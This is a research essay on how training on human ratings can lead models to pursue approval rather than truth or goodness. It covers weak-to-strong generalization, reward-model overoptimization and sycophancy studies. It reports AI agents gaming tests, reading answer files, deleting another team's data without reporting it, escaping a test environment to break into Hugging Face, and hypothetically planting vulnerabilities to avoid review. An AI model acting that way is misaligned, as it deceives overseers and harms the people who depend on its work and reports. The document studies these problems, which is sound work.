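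For two tied concepts, the answer to Davis's demand depends on the labels. If systematic errors are common and follow short rules, the simplest good explanation of the labels includes those rules, and item 20 supplies the argument he asks for. If the labels are always right, "true" and "what the labeler believes" both fit them, and item 20 gives no reason to think "what the labeler believes" is simpler. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues for that case assumes that training favours neither concept, so it cannot settle which one training favours either.

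### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

An early experiment tested which of two tied concepts a simple learner would favour. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) finetuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-way questions, producing 96 models. The training label was correct if the question contained the name Alice and followed a plausible mistake if it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob's labels marked a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. When the question was whether one sentence contradicted another, his labels depended only on whether words such as "not" and "never" appeared.

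The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity at one layer, on questions with Alice's name. For these questions, the correct answer and the answer the model will give are always the same, so the researchers used questions with Bob's name to see which one the probes had learned. Probes in the middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's output.

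In the hardest test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then used on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Each probe's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen true item above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best type of probe scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best type recovered 75 percent of the gap between those two scores.

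This result supports Turner and Pope on one point. A concept of truth was easy to find inside the models, and a probe trained only on easy, correctly labelled examples tended to pick it up. The result also supports Wentworth, because training had connected the models' answers to Bob's rule. They still gave his wrong answers, even though Mallen and colleagues could read the correct ones from their activations. The experiment provides little evidence about goals, since the models' behaviour did not depend on the probes. The models could also use Bob's name to recognise when to apply the wrong rule, but a real labeler's mistakes come with no such signal.

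Models did not learn all of Bob's rules equally well. They had trouble learning the wrong labels from two rules, one that treated the largest city in a region as its capital and one that accepted any author with the right first name. This fits Pope's expectation that a model's existing knowledge sometimes outweighs a false rule.

More data did not always help the probes. Contrast-consistent search looks, mostly without labels, for a direction in a model's activity along which a claim and its negation get opposite answers. It recovered 54 percent of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15 percent when it used all the questions, including Bob's. In a separate test on one model, its recovery fell from 67 percent to about zero when the wording of the questions was varied.

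### Students and weaker supervisors

In the same year, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested directly how far a capable model copies a less capable labeler. They finetuned a small model on correct answers and used its predictions, including its mistakes, as labels to train a larger model. They also trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, as a ceiling. Their measure of success was

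share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is accuracy on new questions. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score zero, and one that ignored every mistake could score one.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20 percent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Students close in size to their supervisors sometimes recovered more than 40 percent, but for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

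Students did copy some errors, since they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers. One would expect this pattern if training first connects the model's behaviour to a concept it already has and then teaches the model the remaining errors.

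Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to do so. This seems to support Pope, who expected that networks would find it hard to model where their labels come from, but Burns and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to human supervisors. Their large models had no special training in predicting smaller models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. They call this difference "imitation saliency" and note that it could make their results too optimistic.

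The researchers tested this in a simplified setting, using a set of science questions. They built supervisors that read only some of a model's internal features and trained students that read all of them, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. The students improved little on these supervisors. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' mistakes with the same number of random ones, the students were much more accurate than their labels. When they instead added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features, the students ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the errors were added. The students had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as expected from the table of misses for random flips and shared misconceptions.

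Students also began to fit the errors much sooner when the researchers put the wrong labels on the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, than when a real weak supervisor made errors at the same rate. A misconception that takes few words to describe is probably closer to the first case than to the scattered mistakes of a small network.

### Strengthening what the model already represents

Developers can deliberately strengthen a model's bias towards concepts it already has. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. For the smallest supervisors and largest student, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under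 Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes a related method that retrains the student on the examples where it is most confident.

In the chatbot setting, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preference labels. This raised the share recovered by about 10 to 20 points. They suggest that this training made the relevant concept more prominent. The conversations may also have carried some information about quality, since people or stronger models had written some of the answers.

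Training on flawed labels also made the truth easier to find inside the student. On a group of language tasks, a linear probe trained with correct answers on the original model was right 72 percent of the time. The same kind of probe was right 78 percent of the time after the model had been finetuned on the weak supervisor's labels, compared with 82 percent for full finetuning on correct answers. As in the models trained on Bob's mistakes, learning from wrong labels had not removed the concept of truth, but researchers needed correct answers to find it.

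One possible explanation for all these gains is that the students had already seen human-level answers in pretraining. To test this, Burns and colleagues used an old image classifier, which was right on 56.6 percent of photographs, to label pictures for two newer networks that had learned from images without labels. The newer networks reached 60.7 and 64.2 percent, closing 58 and 42 percent of the gap. A concept that a network has formed without human labels can therefore help it improve on its supervisor.

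### Why a student copies only some errors

Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should copy them perfectly and so do no better than its supervisor. Later theoretical papers have attributed the student's gains in practice to its early stopping, its stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small), or its inability to represent the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews several of these accounts and observes that many do not guarantee that ordinary training would produce the gain.

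Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make the last explanation exact for a simple student, one that finds the best fit to its labels using a fixed set of features. Divide the supervisor's squared error into the part the student's features can express, the *inherited* error, and the rest, the *filtered* error. Let A be the error the student would still make if all its labels were correct. Then

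supervisor's error = inherited + filtered

student's error = A + inherited,

so the student beats its supervisor only if the filtered error is larger than A. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, and the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers fit an A of 2 and a supervisor's error that divides into parts of 4 and 1. The student does well if its features cannot express the larger part and badly if they can.

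A model pretrained on human text can express a person's misconceptions. If its features could express everything about the truth and everything about the labeler's errors, both A and the filtered error would be zero, and the student would reproduce the labeler. The formula assumes a fixed linear method and squared error, so for finetuned language models it describes a tendency, not a proven result. It does explain how bigger students can copy fewer errors today and still copy human errors faithfully later, because copying depends on which errors the student's features can express.

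More weak labels can help or harm the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that in one regime the student improves on its supervisor only if the number of weak labels lies between two limits, while in another a wide enough student benefits from more of them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its framework, training briefly on weak labels does not bring the student to the right answer even as the data grow, because the pretrained model and the supervisor are both biased and a mixture of two biased sources is generally biased too.

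Experiments with open models suggest another source of the gains. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes how a model that is right 60 percent of the time can learn from one that is right 70 percent of the time and reach 75 percent. The two may know different things, so the supervisor's labels can add to the student's knowledge without replacing it. The experiments paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite these results as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. This is encouraging for questions where supervisor and student have different gaps in their knowledge, but it leaves open what happens when the student knows the answer and also knows that the labeler would reject it.

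### Near-complete recovery in 2026

Recent results are much better than those of 2023, at least with small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), used a model with about 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion on a dataset of preferences between chat answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, and their best method recovered 97 percent.

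Several of the agents' methods rely on the student's existing concepts. One, which recovered 93 percent, searches the student's activity for a direction along which a claim and its negation have opposite values, and gives more weight to weak labels that agree with that direction. Another, which recovered 75 percent, keeps only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit how the student itself groups them.

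However, the agents had indirect access to the correct labels while developing these methods. After each attempt, they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that used the labels to calculate how much of the gap they had recovered. They also found shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right. When Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods to other subjects, one worked for mathematics and programming and the other only for mathematics. A third test, using the production model Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own preference data, showed a gain of half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they had not drawn out the model's own judgments well enough.

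In the chat preference dataset, the "correct" labels record which answers human evaluators rated more highly, as they do in the chatbot task that Burns and colleagues used. A student that recovered the whole gap on these tasks would predict those evaluators' ratings as well as a model trained on them directly. It would then be predicting people's approval instead of a small model's opinion, but approval is itself tied with goodness.

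All the weak-to-strong experiments measured only the students' answers. Wen and colleagues took some of their test questions from different sources than the training questions, but these required the same kind of judgment. A student that ignores some of its supervisor's mistakes might aim at the truth, or it might be an imperfect copy of the supervisor that happens to make different mistakes. EleutherAI, a research group that has run similar experiments, points out that such a student could in principle lower its loss by learning to model its supervisor's inaccuracies. None of the students had to plan, and none could earn a better rating by changing what its supervisor saw. The results are therefore better evidence about which answers training brings out first than about what a capable agent would pursue.

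### When another feature stands out more than truth

The hopeful results all depend on truth being prominent in the model. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests two families of methods in cases where it is not. Both avoid using labels from fallible people on the hard questions. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and looks for answers that are consistent with one another. Easy-to-hard generalization trains on simple questions with reliable labels, such as which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

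In the first test, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

| Feature added to a randomly chosen solution | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with the solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
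| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

In all three cases, the feature was unrelated to the right answer. The largest loss came from a person's agreement, which Canavan and colleagues suggest is more prominent to the model than punctuation or tense. This is a bad sign for the tied pair, because a person's opinion is the feature that training must not favour.

Another test used comments from a fact-checking website, each with a label for accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method gave answers that matched it. When the prompt asked whether the comment was accurate, the answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy for every method except a group that combined many separate probes. In a similar test on news-site comments, nearly all the methods, when asked about sexual explicitness, gave answers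 that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

In these cases, having the concept is not enough. Even if a model represents both accuracy and political leaning, a learner that takes whichever concept stands out may still find political leaning, whatever the prompt requests. This error is mild compared with an AI that aims at the wrong thing, since the researchers only read answers from a pretrained model and did not train it to pursue anything. They also did not test finetuning or the weak-to-strong methods, including the confidence loss that worked well for Burns and colleagues. That loss strengthens whatever the student already favours, so it might strengthen the wrong feature in situations like these.

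In another test relevant to goodness, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. They wanted methods to be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the political claims. With every method, the mathematics accounted for less than 60 percent of the variation in scores, where 50 percent would mean that scores varied equally for both. The methods sorted claims about values with about as much confidence as mathematics solutions, and the scores did not show which concept they were using to do it.

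## How far approval departs from goodness when it is optimised

Suppose training has produced a model that aims at outcomes people approve of instead of good outcomes. On cases like those in training, little is lost, because approval and goodness differ only where labelers err, which was 3 cases in 100 in the earlier example. But a capable system compares many possible actions and picks the one it expects to earn the most approval, so its choices may well include the cases where approval is most mistaken.

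### Why searching for approval finds the mistakes

Suppose a model writes many answers to a question and submits the one raters would score highest. Of every 1,000 answers, 999 are ordinary. Their goodness is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and their approval, the score raters give them, equals it exactly. The other answer is a trap, which raters score at 12 although its goodness is −20. Among answers drawn at random, approval and goodness have a correlation of 0.94.

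The best of n ordinary answers has an average goodness of 10n/(n + 1), and the chance that at least one of n answers is a trap is 1 − 0.999^n. Any trap outscores every ordinary answer, so the average goodness of the submitted answer is

0.999^n × 10n/(n + 1) − 20 × (1 − 0.999^n).

| Answers compared | Chance of submitting a trap | Average approval | Average goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
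| 10 | 1.0% | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | −9.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 12.0 | −20.0 |

Goodness peaks at about 8.9, when the model compares 17 or 18 answers. Beyond that, goodness falls while approval keeps rising, so someone watching only the approval scores would miss the decline.

Now suppose instead that raters are never off by more than ε on any answer. Write A for approval and G for goodness. The submitted answer has the highest approval, so

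G(submitted) ≥ A(submitted) − ε ≥ A(best) − ε ≥ G(best) − 2ε,

where "best" is the answer with the greatest goodness. With ε = 0.5, the search never loses more than one point, whether it compares ten answers or ten billion. Yet the raters' average error could be as large as 0.5, about 15 times the average of 0.032 in the example with traps. Average error is therefore a poor guide to the loss under search, which depends on how bad the errors are among the answers that raters score highest.

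This effect is known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Wentworth, Eli Tyre described trying at age 20 to read as many pages a day as possible and drifting towards lighter books. Wentworth holds that Goodhart's law concerns generalisation, not approximation, and that an approximation does no harm if it is accurate everywhere. Tyre thought the page count was a counterexample because it seemed to be merely an imperfect approximation. By the bound above, the two descriptions agree, since the page count was a fair measure for the books Tyre had been reading but far off for the light ones Tyre moved to.

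Harder search does not always make things worse. Suppose approval is goodness plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions, goodness with variance 1 and the error with variance s². Among answers with approval u, the average goodness is

u / (1 + s²),

so with s = 1, half of any gain in approval is a gain in goodness, however extreme u becomes. A commenter on the dialogue, who had proved theorems about such cases with Drake Thomas, pointed out that unlimited selection on approval brings unlimited goodness if extreme values of goodness are more common than extreme errors. Another commenter objected that the errors are unlikely to be independent of goodness. In the example with traps they are not, because the only large error falls on the only terrible answer. The first commenter agreed that independence was the weakest assumption, but defended the general picture, in which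 the error consists of parts of goodness that approval leaves out and parts of approval, such as tricks on the overseer, that have nothing to do with goodness.

### Overoptimising a reward model

The rise and fall shown in the table appeared early in work on language models. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence kept the model near its starting point. This divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become to write them. As they weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Some of the most heavily optimised summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

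Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings at every step would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked the results with the gold one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed

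d(α − βd) when they picked the best of n answers, and

d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at d = α/β, so moving twice as far as the best point wipes out the whole gain. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the damage. Optimising a larger language model against the same reward model did not make the damage noticeably worse.

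Both experiments treat the rater's verdict, real or simulated, as the standard, so they measure how far the reward model departs from the raters. More ratings narrow that gap but cannot narrow the one between the raters' approval and actual quality, which neither experiment could detect. Wentworth made this objection when Davis cited the summary experiment as a sign that researchers can study such problems before they become dangerous.

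Developers have run into the first gap in practice. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), warned that developers cannot run reinforcement learning from human feedback for long, because the model soon learns answers that game the reward model.

### Convincing the rater

To see the second gap, researchers need raters who can be wrong and a separate way to find the right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions about long passages and programming problems, which have known answers or reliable tests, and gave raters only about three to ten minutes per item. After training on feedback, the models were better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

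Approval can rise a long way in this way without the answers getting any better. Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong, and people accept 80 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60 percent. If acceptance of wrong answers rises by 24 points, overall approval rises to 72 percent, even though the model gives no more correct answers than before.

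Without being asked to, the trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the few tests a hurried person would think of. The experiment is weaker evidence of how large the gap would be for raters with more time, since the time limit contributed to the raters' mistakes.

Sycophancy is the same effect in ordinary conversation. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three commercial models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. The models gave way in 58 percent of cases. They moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 44 percent of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in 15 percent. Agreeing with the user therefore helped more often than it hurt in this test, as one would expect when approval and truth mostly coincide. But much of that result depended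 on how often the test's design made the user right.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a case where people prefer the answer that serves them worse. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that model again, so their feedback would reward the behaviour that harmed them.

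In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Automatic evaluations had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the update, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The extra data about users' approval had made the model worse. OpenAI noticed the problem quickly because flattery is easy to see from outside the conversation.

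Sycophancy has not disappeared. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. In it, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model from November, scored 17.0 percent for sycophancy and 30.7 percent for dark patterns, which are tricks that steer users against their own interests. These figures can't be compared with those from 2025 because the tests differ.

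### Errors inside preference data

A search against a reward model can only exploit errors that the model has learned. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in a widely used collection of 160,800 pairs of answers, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful answer. Training an open reward model on these pairs raised its agreement with the human choices from 57 to 74 percent, so it still preferred the rejected answer in 26 percent of pairs. In 8 percent of pairs, the model had agreed with the human choice before training but disagreed afterwards.

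The 26 percent is not a measure of the raters' error rate. A separate language model, which judged the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the people on 86 percent of the pairs where the reward model had sided with them both before and after training, and on 34 percent of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with them both times. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noisy labels. When two separately trained models both reject a human choice, the person may have made a mistake, or the models may share an error about what counts as helpful.

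Their analysis of style bears more directly on search. They estimated how many points each feature of an answer added to its reward, holding the other features constant. Training on the ratings moved the model in the right direction, raising the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and cutting the effect of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. By these estimates, making a harmful answer eloquent still recovers about two fifths of the reward it loses by being harmful. Rewriting answers in a more positive tone also made the reward model's scores match the human choices less often.

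*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) looks for these weaknesses without training a language model to exploit them. It defines a bias as a consistent preference that developers do not want. One language model proposes biases after reading sample answers and their rewards, the researchers measure how strongly the reward model favours each one, and another language model suggests variations on the most promising. Consistency matters because optimisation can exploit the same preference repeatedly, whereas a random error in one answer's score does not help with the next.

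### Passing without solving

Many models now learn from automatic tests as well as ratings. The gap between apparent and real success is easier to measure with tests, because an auditor can read what the agent did. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that satisfies the scoring without doing the job.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 22 frontier models on 23 hacking exercises. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes came from cheating. Some models had looked up published solutions, and others had read the answer from the test's own files. Individual models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rates. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity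 tasks in the same month. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Results on less specialised work vary much more. Gray Swan tested 20 models on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

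| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order among the best models means little, since an average of 0.8 percent could come from one scenario in which the agent cheated one time in five. The spread matters more, because all these companies train models with some mixture of ratings and tests, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Google alone has models at 8 and 63 percent. Imperfect feedback therefore does not lead to one fixed degree of cheating, and the outcome must depend heavily on how developers choose their tasks, scoring and training data. Cheating also does not simply grow with ability,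 because GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest public models. However, the rates count only the cheating that Gray Swan detected, so a model that cheated more subtly would have a lower rate.

A model's cheating rate can also change with its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94 percent cheated when the one they saw had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the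 others. A low cheating rate for one agent working alone is therefore weak evidence that a large group of copies sharing their work will rarely cheat.

### Slightly off everywhere or far off in places

In Davis's dialogue *and all the shoggoths merely players*, the optimist, Simplicia, makes the case for a small loss by citing experiments in which networks learned to read digits despite mostly wrong labels. Simplicia asks why biased ratings should lead to death and not to "a small performance reduction". The pessimist, Doomimir, never answers. In the discussion afterwards, a commenter offered Yudkowsky's item 20 as the standard reply, and Davis admitted not properly understanding it.

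As explained earlier, random labels are a poor model of systematic error. But a system that copies a mistake its raters make 3 percent of the time may still be wrong only 3 percent of the time.

In the dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth answers that the word "bias" is misleading because it suggests ratings are only a little off. He thinks that in many kinds of situation, human ratings are "predictably spectacularly far off" from what people want. In terms of the earlier example, he denies that ε is small everywhere. His first examples come from ordinary life. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95 percent of the day in queues, but queues make up perhaps 30 percent of the memory. People underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness, and overestimate the lasting effect of a crippling injury. A commenter added that most people, if asked the highest price worth paying to save one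 child from leukaemia, will say there is no limit. An AI that acted on that answer would spend everything on the first child.

These cases show that ratings can be badly wrong and that people live with the result. Wentworth concedes this, comparing mild optimisation of ratings to the modern economy, which he thinks has made most people visibly well off but often not very happy or satisfied. He expects catastrophe only from a strong system that aims at the ratings themselves, and describes three forms it might take. If the system's concept is what a person would say on seeing snapshots from certain places, it arranges those places to win approval and can do anything with the rest of the world. If the concept refers to the actual raters, it might lock them into suits that press the approval button. If it refers to the record of their clicks, it fills the database with approvals.

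Tyre objected that developers would penalise such behaviour in simulated tests. Wentworth replied that a system with an accurate picture of its training would refrain in the simulation, because the real people outside the simulation would rate it badly. Once it could reach those people, the same aim of getting good ratings would lead it to seize them. It would not have to plan ahead or hide anything during training, because one rule produces both behaviours.

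Tyre also hoped that a trillion examples of happy lives would determine every feature of happiness that matters, even if they left some unimportant ones open. An AI might then conclude that simulated people are as good as biological ones, which Tyre would accept, but it would not replace people with unconscious copies that only act happy. However, a rater would see the same behaviour from such a copy as from a happy person, so the labels cannot rule the copies out.

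Wentworth agrees with part of this. He thinks an AI that really aimed at a human-like concept of happiness might turn out all right, but he doubts that training on ratings would produce such an AI.

### Whether an agent searches against its own values

Turner disputes the inference that an agent with flawed values will make disastrous choices. In the discussion of the diamond proposal, Wentworth had argued that if every value in an agent is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one, some actions will probably fool all of them at once, because conditions that break one tend to break others. Turner replied that an agent's values guide its search for plans, but the agent doesn't search for whatever plan its values respond to most strongly. Suppose an agent's internal diamond detector also responds very strongly to certain diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year.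 A search through all possible plans for the strongest response would end with bacteria. On Turner's account, the agent instead looks for plans that lead to diamonds, and if it can foresee that an odd plan would fool its detector, it has a reason to avoid thinking further about that plan. Human values probably have similar flaws, yet people who like sweets generally get them.

The argument is strongest for an agent that values something close to goodness. It gives much less protection when the agent values approval, the case this section began with. A plan that fools the raters really would bring approval, so such an agent makes no error in rating the plan highly and has no reason to avoid it. Turner's defence then depends on the agent having other values that weigh against the plan, such as a dislike of deceiving people. Turner does expect training to produce many values, of which approval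 is only one.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, training optimised against ratings or a reward model and ended up producing answers that were scored wrongly. Wentworth's view explains these results well, and they are consistent with Turner's, because the ratings were outside the agent. Turner's view better explains restraint. Davis asked why GPT-4 never threatened or bribed its raters, though it could easily have thought of doing so. His explanation was that this kind of training makes a model more like its past rewarded behaviour, and bribery was far from where it started. Wentworth thought that threats and bribes from a chatbot don't work. He recalled a Boy Scouts exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open a closed fist. Only two succeeded, one by paying a dollar and Wentworth by tricking his partner into thinking the exercise was over.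 On his view, one should expect models to use tricks, as they did in the reading and programming experiments.

The 2026 cheating rates don't fit either view well. Agents that can find a shortcut but usually don't take it are hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong model simply pursues its score. But all but one of the models in the Dreadnode audit cheated, and the agents in Vaid's experiments started cheating as soon as they saw it done, which suggests that their objections to it were weak. One commenter on the Tyre dialogue suggested a way to reconcile the two views, which was that Turner's arguments made sense for systems like ChatGPT, which learn by imitation and from ratings of single actions, but not for systems that plan more powerfully.

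### How much a system can reach

Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, also ties the size of the loss to how capable a system is. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) thought that developers were already learning goals that were not quite what people want, but that this did little harm because the models could not do much and did not pursue those goals coherently in new situations.

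Dragan's example starts with a model that learns to write code changes that reviewers accept. Its reward is closer to "changes that get deployed" than to "changes that do what people want", and as long as people review each change, the difference amounts to a few subtle bugs. Later the developers trust the model enough to let it run experiments with fewer checks. Its goal is the same, but the best way to pursue it is now to slip in a vulnerability that lets it deploy more changes without review. Dragan adds that the model would probably know that people do not want this. That knowledge makes things worse because it gives the model a reason to hide its actions, whereas people could correct a model that believed its goal was what they wanted and so hid nothing.

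The first of her two reasons has weakened since then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), they had escaped from a controlled test environment and were trying to find the answers to the test. Trying to score well on a test is harmless in a system that can only write text, but it led these agents to break into another company.

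That incident was obvious, but Wentworth expects most of the loss to come from errors that nobody notices and so nobody corrects. Raters reward a falsehood they all believe, or detailed citations they have no time to check. They score advice as soon as they read it, so a choice that works well for a few years but does great damage over decades, as leaded petrol did, gets the same approval as a sound one.

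## What can separate a tied pair

To separate goodness from approval, or truth from belief, trainers have to add cases the existing labels lack, where the two differ and the training signal follows the intended concept.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, state a version of the first requirement. They treat preference data like a medical trial, with the pair of answers as the treatment and the labeler's choice as the outcome. To learn how each feature of an answer affects the choice, trainers need every combination of features to have some chance of appearing. Their framework does not cover the second requirement, because it is designed to predict what labelers prefer, whether or not the labelers are right.

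Suppose each question has two possible answers. Let d be the share of labelled questions on which the intended concept and its rival give different answers, and let f be the share of those on which the label agrees with the intended concept. After n labels, the intended concept has matched

n × d × (2f − 1)

more labels than its rival. If d is zero, more data changes nothing, and if f is below one half, more data favours the rival. In the earlier example, where labelers share misconceptions on 3 percent of questions, d is 0.03 and f is 0.

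Any new signal also introduces a new candidate, "whatever this signal would report", that fits the training data as well as the intended concept does. A remedy can rule out the old correlate without ruling out this one, in which case it matters how often and how badly the new candidate is wrong.

### Labelers with more time and help

Suppose hurried labelers are wrong on 3 percent of questions, and an hour with a search engine lets them correct two thirds of those errors. Among 100,000 careful labels, 2,000 disagree with what a hurried labeler believes, 1,000 disagree with the truth, and none disagree with what a careful labeler believes. Careful labels therefore fit the truth better than they fit the hurried labeler's belief, but they fit the careful labeler's belief best. The extra hour is still worthwhile, since a model that copies the careful labeler is wrong a third as often as one that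 copies the hurried labeler.

AI assistants can provide some of that care more cheaply. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave an AI assistant to people fact-checking AI-written text. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, they trusted it more appropriately.

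*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI help affects the errors that matter most for oversight. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reliable answers, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Three people judged each question, and the study used their most common answer. In one condition, a Claude Sonnet model offered its three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. The table converts the published percentages into counts per 1,000 questions.

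| Who was right | People working alone | People shown the AI's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both the people and the AI | 498 | 546 |
| Only the people | 127 | 71 |
| Only the AI | 155 | 107 |
| Neither | 220 | 276 |

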